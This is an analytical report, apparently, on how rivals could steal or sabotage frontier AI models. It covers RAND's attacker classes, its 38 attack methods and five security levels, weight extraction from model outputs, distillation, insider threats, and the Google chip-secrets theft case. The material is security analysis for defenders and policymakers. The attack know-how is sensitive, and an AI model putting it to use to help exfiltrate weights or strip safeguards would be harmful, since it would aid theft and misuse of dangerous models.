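# Stealing a frontier AI model, sabotaging its training and finishing the work: threats to the leader in an international AI race

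## What a lead in AI consists of and how a rival could end it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems built so far. A few companies make them. The strongest are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind), and a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, trails them by some months. A lead in AI usually means how far a rival is behind the leader, counted in months of the leader's own progress. The American government takes this lead seriously. It titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts, and President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks argued that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts".

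A rival can close the gap by working faster. It can also steal what the leader has made, sabotage what the leader is still making, or do both and then finish the work itself. How much the rival would gain depends on what the leader has.

### What the leader has

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion weights, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. At one or two bytes each, they would fit on a single disk drive.

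Developers produce the weights using training data and algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that let them get more capability from the same computing power. The weights, data and insights are all information, so a thief can copy them while the owner keeps the originals and may never notice the theft.

Skilled people are different because a rival can hire them. Higher pay currently draws them to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

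The remaining part of a lead is compute, the processing power available for training and running models. A rival can't copy a data centre, so it has to build its own, or buy, rent or smuggle the chips. If it can do none of these, it can still try to destroy the leader's data centres. The leaders are also furthest ahead in compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

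*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of why that matters. A developer that invests *i* in training compute gets performance *p* = *f*(*i*), where *f* is the efficiency with which money turns into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so *f* improves every year. Followers can then reach last year's frontier on smaller budgets, but the leader's bigger budget also buys more performance, so the frontier advances. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 illustrates the effect for followers. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, it reached 148 in January 2026, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

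In this model, a thief who takes algorithmic insights gets the leader's *f* but keeps its own smaller *i*. A thief who takes the weights gets the leader's *p* without paying for it, but only for the AI system it stole.

### How a frontier model is made, and where a rival can get in

Developers first collect and filter a very large body of data, including text, code and images. In pre-training, the model learns by predicting this data piece by piece, and the training process adjusts the model's weights after each batch. A training run lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips. Hardware fails in a run that long, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which they can restart.

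Post-training then makes the model useful. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The last stage is deployment, when the developer puts the weights on many machines for customers to use. Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it.

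| Stage | What a thief could take | What a saboteur could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The collection and the methods for filtering it | Corrupt the data so that the model learns badly |
| Pre-training | Code, settings, results of experiments | Damage chips, power or cooling, or quietly alter the code |
| Checkpoints | A half-trained model | Delete or spoil the saved copies |
| Post-training | The finished weights, the training tasks | Distort the tasks or the scoring |
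| Deployment | The weights, or the model's outputs for training a rival model (distillation) | Shut down the data centres that serve customers |

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, protect fairly well against obvious sabotage. If an attacker cuts the power, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint and loses perhaps hours or days of work, provided that the chips and the saved copies survive. Checkpoints help much less against covert degradation, which is sabotage that makes a project underperform without its owner noticing, because an undetected fault is saved in the checkpoints too.

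### Steal, sabotage, finish

Stolen weights include the leader's progress only up to the day of the theft, so their value depends on what the thief can do with them next. Suppose a follower is four months behind and closes the gap by stealing the leader's best weights. If the follower can run the model but cannot improve it, the leader is four months ahead again after four months. If the theft lets the follower advance at half the leader's speed, regaining that lead takes eight months.

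A thief that has stolen a model needs compute for most of what it can do next. Every running copy of the model occupies chips, so a thief with few chips can run few copies. The newest models add to this problem because developers now let them use more compute to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. A thief short of chips would have to give up some of that performance or serve fewer users. Improving the model takes still more compute. Reinforcement learning and the training run for the next generation both require it, and so do the experiments that precede them, which according to Epoch AI take up most of the compute that AI companies buy.

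The same limit applies to stolen insights. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing. It doubts that distillation and copied insights can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, though it concedes that its evidence is limited. Stolen weights would help a rival more than either, because the rival would not need to train that model at all.

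Sabotage gives the rival time to catch up but adds nothing to its capabilities. Halting the leader for four months would erase a four-month lead if the follower kept up its speed. The follower would probably slow down somewhat, because followers get some of their speed from seeing what leaders have shown to be possible, and a halted leader would show them less. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI.

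Combining theft with sabotage avoids the weaknesses of each. The rival steals a checkpoint or the finished weights, damages the original project, and continues from the copy while the owner repairs the damage. In theory, this is the most rewarding of the three options, but it is also the hardest to carry out. To continue training a half-trained model, the rival needs the leader's code, data and know-how as well as the weights, and roughly as many chips as the original run used. A rival with all of this is already close to being a leader, while any other would mostly just gain the use of a good model for a while.

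### How large the lead was in 2026

The usual measure of the lead in AI compares closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This roughly tracks the gap between the United States and China, since the strongest closed models are American and most of the strongest open ones are Chinese.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That is 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI instead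 required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked only at hacking skill. In July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by this measure open models had moved closer to the frontier. AISI cautions that the result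 does not cover other skills or predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Estimates for a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, show how much the measured gap depends on the test. DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. AISI had V4 Pro five months behind on its short cyber tasks and further behind on its simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind across a range of benchmarks. Later estimates fall within this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months on cyber in October 2026, and late that year 80,000 Hours gave six and a half months for China's best models across dozens of tests. Four to eight months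 seems a fair summary. It is less clear whether the gap is growing. AISI saw it narrow on cyber, but the Council on Foreign Relations thinks it may be widening as American companies use AI to speed up their own research.

A single company's lead is smaller than its country's. In Epoch AI's data for late May, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Claude Opus 4.7 156 and the best open model, Kimi K2.6, 152. Their margins of error all overlapped.

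All these figures also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. As scaling01 stresses in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this differs from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which depends on compute, talent and how much AI speeds up the work, and could well be longer. Stealing the leader's weights would eliminate that wait.

The true gap may be larger than the published one. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI can also score only the models that companies release, and leading developers sometimes hold back their best ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic,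 for example, has offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work.

Followers also hold things back, so a comparison of public models may miss strength on both sides. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights and that Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. A thief inside a leading company would target the unreleased model, and would gain more than the gap between public models suggests.

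### The public record of theft

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights. The best-known intrusion of 2026 was not such a theft either. A handful of leaks and near misses are on record.

The closest case involving model weights is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone put the files on a public file-sharing network. Nobody had to break into Meta, because many people already had copies. Meta could not get the files back, and Pilz and colleagues treat any release of weights as irreversible for that reason.

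Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. In the terms used above, this was a theft of algorithmic insights, though their value is unknown. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no tie to a foreign government.

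In the 2026 case, a small group from a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day in April when Anthropic announced that a limited number of companies could test it. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group kept using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Such access is worth less than the weights because the owner can cut it off once it finds out, and the intruders can't run or modify the model on their own machines.

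None of these episodes seems to have needed the skills of a state intelligence service. Two of the three involved outsiders to whom the developer had given access. A competent state would try to leave no trace, and a company that found one might keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about a much smaller loss. The absence of a confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

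## RAND's study of how model weights could be stolen

Few thefts of AI models are on record, so anyone who wants to know how easily a rival could steal one has to ask people who attack and defend computer systems for a living. Sella Nevo and five co-authors did so for *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), published by RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. The study examines in detail who could steal a frontier model and how. It covers only theft of the weights, not sabotage, poisoned training data or the theft of code or know-how.

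RAND's study focuses on the weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while in 2024 a thousand tokens (about 750 words) from such a model cost less than half a cent. A thief would also need the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but could perhaps work it out from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the owner can no longer monitor its use, and the thief can train away any safeguards.

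In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said that a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That seems right for a terrorist group or a small state. The best Chinese developers, about four to eight months behind in 2026, would probably gain less. Nevo worried more about someone doing harm with a dangerous model than about competition between countries.

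### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacities, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers taking an easy opportunity | One, with broad skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
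| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND put insiders and syndicates together in OC3, despite their differences, because defending against either costs about the same. A disgruntled researcher may have little money and no hacking skill, but starts with access that outsiders would need months to get. From OC4 upwards, attackers can also count on legal cover, intercepted communications and agents on the ground. The leading countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5, where the attackers' expertise is years ahead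 of anything public.

In an AI race, a company spying on a competitor without government help would probably fall into OC3, and a government acting on its behalf into OC4 or OC5. An OC4 operation costs at most about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. That budget excludes the hacking tools and networks the state has already paid for, but the state would have those even if it didn't use them on an AI company.

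### The 38 attack methods

RAND searched the literature and interviewed 32 experts to list the ways attackers could reach the weights. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. The rest worked in the security industry, did independent AI research or studied insider threats. RAND included a method if a real attack had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The resulting list has 38 methods in nine categories.

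The most familiar methods exploit faults in software. The most valuable faults are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. In Operation Triangulation, spies used four of them to break into the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, but states can collect them in bulk. According to RAND, China requires anyone who finds one to tell the government before telling the maker. Layers of defence that would stop an attacker with two zero-days may not stop one with fifty.

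Stealing a password or other credential is often simpler. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung largely by tricking people.

Attackers can also weaken the security systems that protect the weights, though few have the means. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the encrypted messages of dozens of countries for decades. Finding an unguarded copy of the weights is much easier. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people. An AI developer might similarly overlook a leftover checkpoint or a researcher's temporary copy. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, roughly 20 times the size of a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each.

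Five of the methods are specific to AI. Attackers have used flaws in Ray, a software framework common at leading AI companies, to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing time. A thief can also try to infer a model's weights from its answers, since each answer carries a little information about them. Researchers used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. Expert opinions on whether anyone could extract a whole model this way ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". RAND includes distillation in this category because it can produce a working imitation of the model.

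Disconnecting a computer from the internet protects it less than one might expect, because people still carry data to and from it. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to attack disconnected computers over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happens about 300 times a year on classified networks that are supposed to be isolated.

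Other attackers enter the building themselves. Men posing as overnight janitors planted devices that record keystrokes at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. During Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

An attacker who can't break into a company directly may get in through one of its suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, which Nevo attributes to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attackers hid a backdoor in a software update. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them to break into, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The attack went unnoticed for about 14 months. In another case, thieves stole financial data on 110 million customers of the American retailer Target after getting in through its heating and ventilation contractor.

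In the last category, human intelligence, attackers bribe or blackmail an employee or get an agent hired. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, also got in through people. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the operation set up several front companies just to get one mechanic inside.

### How the experts rated them

The experts rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, for more than 80%. The ratings assumed one operation against an average technology company with basic protections. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if finishing the theft required other methods. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, revised them and held workshops where the experts could argue. It also overruled anyone who called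 an attack infeasible for a class that had already carried it out.

The table gives the highest rating in each category, which belongs to whichever method the experts thought most likely to work.

| Category | Methods | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Stealing credentials | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
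| Going around the main defences | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching protected data and networks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

None of the 38 methods scored a 4 or 5 for amateurs, and only two did for lone professionals. Thirteen did for crime syndicates and insiders, 18 for a state's standard operations and 29 for its top-priority ones. A state that makes an AI company one of its few top priorities therefore gains 11 promising methods, as many as a crime syndicate has over a lone professional, but it also has to spend up to a hundred times as much.

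The experts gave nine attack methods a score of 1 for every class up to OC3 and a higher score for states. (RAND counts eight in its text and about a dozen in its summary.) The nine include getting an agent hired, defeating the cameras and locks that control entry to a building, and reading secrets from a machine's electricity use or sound. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of these.

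### Why one file is so hard to guard

A developer can encrypt the weights in storage, but chips need the unencrypted numbers to run the model, so ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights during use. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights. RAND's experts most favoured confidential computing as a remedy, in which the hardware protects data even during use, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for AI companies to rely on.

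The weights are also used in many settings. RAND lists training, research, the company's own use of the model, the service it sells to customers and, in some cases, deployment on another organisation's premises. The customer service is difficult to isolate because customers expect it to be online at all hours.

Employees could also leak the weights. Nevo asks his listeners to suppose that 50 employees can read the weights and that each has a 98% chance of not leaking them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. With ten employees it would be about 82%. The 98% is only an illustration, and Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be that sure of them. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. But most employees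 don't need to copy the weights, so a developer can let them work with the model through software that makes copying difficult.

Even a company with perfect staff depends on chips, drivers, cloud services and open-source code that others made. Nevo calls the infrastructure for machine learning "shockingly insecure" and blames the rush to market. He says that hardly anyone audits the built-in software of graphics chips and that common training tools rely on enormous amounts of outside code.

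The size of the weights file helps the defender. Nobody can memorise a terabyte, whereas an employee can carry an algorithmic insight out in their head, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company can also cap the speed at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At a hypothetical 100 kilobytes a second, copying a terabyte would take almost four months. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work. A network cap also doesn't stop a thief from carrying off a disk.

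### The five security levels

RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. A protective measure belongs to the lowest level at which the experts rated the attack it guards against above 1.

A company reaches SL1 by using modern commercial products sensibly: it updates its software, limits who can see what, and requires a second proof of identity at login. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy their security rather than build it. SL1 stops only the most trivial attackers.

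SL2 requires the same good practice everywhere. The company keeps the weights only on servers, tracks every copy, issues physical security keys for sensitive access and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. This should stop most opportunistic professionals. It doesn't cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at this level.

At SL3 the company has to assume that the attacker is already inside. Staff reach the weights only through interfaces that resist copying, and particularly sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company watches for insider threats, sets traps for intruders and hires elite teams to attack it with full access to its designs and code. It also needs two independent layers of defence, so that a single zero-day is not enough to steal the weights, and it checks its suppliers, including those for air conditioning.

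SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of states, and at this level RAND no longer relies on software at the critical points. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use. The number of independent security layers rises to four. The company vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and hires people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than SL3 does.

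At SL5 the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. It makes hardware and software itself or buys them only from extremely reliable sources, protects the staff who handle sensitive material, and builds eight independent layers of security. RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says more cautiously that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, partly because some of the equipment did not exist, and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

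### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are judgements, because there have been too few leaks to calculate frequencies. RAND could draw on only one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA, or two counting a model that the French company Mistral admitted had leaked in January 2024. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion.

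The ratings also don't give the probability that someone steals a model. A theft takes several steps, and if three steps each have an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only about half the time. Leading AI companies also presumably have better defences than the average technology company that the experts imagined. But attackers can try again. A method with a 10% chance of success gets a 1, which RAND treats as infeasible, yet in ten independent attempts it would work at least once about 65% of the time. This is a weakness in how RAND assigned measures to levels when the attacker is a state that can run 100 operations a year.

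The scores also mix ability with willingness, because RAND asked whether an attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. Military takeover gets only a 2 for the most capable states, although RAND says they could seize a data centre without too much difficulty. The cost and likely retaliation deter them. A state that thought it was about to lose a decisive race might accept both, so the scores for the most aggressive methods could rise without any change in technology.

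Experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The study is therefore least certain about the attackers that matter most in an international race. RAND suspects that it underestimates attackers, since spies may use methods nobody has discovered. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The study also assumed a foreign thief working in secret. A company would find it harder to protect its weights if its own government were willing to spy or use force at home.

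Some people involved in the study have a stake in the subject. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* names Dan Lahav, the security company's chief executive, as a co-author, and firms like his sell protection against the threats the study describes. Interviewees from AI companies may have had the opposite incentive, to play down measures that would slow their work. These interests don't mean the ratings are wrong, and anyone can check the past attacks that RAND cites.

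RAND calls its benchmarks preliminary and warns against using them as a standard. It did not test whether a company that follows the list for SL3 can withstand OC3 attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used RAND's 2024 security levels for weights as their starting point in 2026. The think tank IFP wants American defence, intelligence and AI testing bodies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and to test them in a government facility.

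The ratings for weak attackers are probably the most out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans on hacking tasks. An earlier RAND study had found that people with AI assistance did not do significantly better and almost never solved the harder challenges. The 2026 paper concluded that by April of that year AI had made offensive hacking much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. In 2024 RAND's experts had given amateurs a 1 on 28 of the 38 methods. An amateur with a capable agent may now belong in a higher class, at least for attacks that need only a computer.

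## The theft of Google's AI chip and supercomputer secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. He took designs and software plans for the machines Google uses to train its models, but no model weights. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

### What Ding took

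Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this job gave him authorised access to the documents he later copied. Prosecutors sorted them into seven categories. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google designs for AI. Two concern Google's machines for graphics chips (GPUs) and the software that manages them, and two concern a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together, the documents describe how to make thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

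The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The indictment alleged more than 1,000 files, and prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. A page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the text of all 14,000 pages would be about 42 megabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, it could leave a network in about seven minutes, while a terabyte of model weights would take almost four months. Diagrams would add to the size of the documents, but a cap on outgoing data would hardly slow down a theft of this kind.

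Within a month of the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. That November he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

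### How Google missed the theft and then found it

Google had guards, badge-controlled doors and a system that monitored data transfers. It also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Ding still went unnoticed for 18 months. He copied text from internal documents into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which according to the indictment helped him avoid immediate detection.

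On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within days. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

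Google discovered the main theft only around 29 December, after learning that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

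The evidence had been in Google's records for more than a year before anyone had a reason to look for it. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders like Ding. If he had kept his new company secret, he might well have left the country with the files.

### The verdict, the sentence and what nobody showed

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of stealing trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of documents. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to it. After an 11-day trial the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts.

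In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because of the timing. Prosecutors said the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. By then, Chhabria wrote, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

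The theft convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. At sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That is hard to reconcile with his August ruling, which called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

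Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October 2026 the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

Nobody has shown publicly that a rival gained anything from the theft. Ding argued before the trial that he had never managed to disclose the secrets, according to Courthouse News. Chhabria ruled that the espionage law did not require disclosure, so the trial didn't have to settle whether anyone else received the documents. Neither the indictment nor the Justice Department's account of the trial describes anything that Zhisuan built with them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* predicted that the sentence would depend partly on the value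 of what he took. Sentencing guidelines recommended only zero to six months, which suggests that prosecutors had not established a large loss.

The documents would have been hard to use, because copying a TPU requires a factory that can make advanced chips, and copying Google's platform also requires ten thousand chips to connect. But a Chinese company designing its own chips to replace American ones faces many of the problems Google has already solved, and detailed plans could save it years of mistakes.

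### What know-how adds to stolen weights

Stolen know-how doesn't give a thief a model to run immediately, but unlike stolen weights, it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's study of weights to algorithmic insights in 2026, illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before it was published could have made every language model they trained from then on much more useful.

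This matters most to a rival that wants to steal and complete an unfinished model. From the weights alone, the rival can't learn which data to use next, how to set up the reinforcement learning or which approaches the leader has already tried and abandoned. The researchers note that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, but a thief would have to reconstruct the rest by experiment, which takes time and chips. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded all earlier research and experiments, many of which a thief with the finished recipe could skip.

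The study's definition of insights covers methods for training a model, improving it afterwards, and running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. The definition excludes chips and data, so much of what Ding took falls outside it. His documents would still have served the same purpose of getting more out of a given amount of money and hardware.

Past progress in algorithms gives an estimate of how much more a thief could do with the same chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After *m* months, the same chips can therefore do work that would have taken about 2^(*m*/8) times as much compute with the old methods, which is called a gain in effective compute. The gain is about 2.8-fold after one year and eightfold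 after two, so a thief with 10,000 chips and two years of stolen insights could do work that would otherwise have needed about 80,000 chips.

But a thief has to be two years behind to gain that much. China's best models trail the leader's in performance by four to eight months. If their developers trail by as much in know-how, stealing every insight the leader has would multiply their effective compute by 1.4 to 2. Part of the performance lag comes from having fewer chips, so the lag in know-how, and the gain from theft, could be smaller.

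The researchers also suggest that stolen algorithms could offset a shortage of hardware. That is true if the goal is to match the leader's older models, but the thief would still have too few chips to compete with the current ones. The training compute of frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year, faster than algorithmic efficiency has improved. A thief that can't expand its hardware at a similar rate will fall behind again, even with the leader's full training recipe.

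### How much a rival would have learned anyway

The threefold figure measures the progress of the whole field, and much of that progress was public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the core work on learning from human feedback appeared the same year. Anyone could use these ideas without stealing them. A thief gains only the difference between what the leader knows and what the thief would have known by then without the theft.

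Ideas spread in several ways besides papers. Chinese developers release open-weight models, often with technical reports, and researchers take their experience with them when they change employers. Some ideas are visible from the outside, as the reasoning in OpenAI's o1 was. Other developers may reach the same result independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call how long an insight stays valuable its shelf life, and say it can range from weeks to years. They don't estimate how much the owner would lose from any particular theft.

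Secrecy therefore probably protects broad ideas less than the ninefold figure suggests. It should better protect the detailed engineering that companies rarely publish and outsiders can't see, such as the settings that keep a training run stable on thousands of chips. Most of Ding's documents covered this kind of engineering. Broad ideas are also harder to keep secret, because a single sentence may be enough to convey one. Experts told the researchers that an insight as important as the transformer's could leak through a chat at a party.

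### Guarding what people know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and consulted 20 experts in AI and security, half of them remotely. They listed 44 methods of attack, most of them from RAND's study of model weights. Six are new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, former employees taking what they know elsewhere, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks insights.

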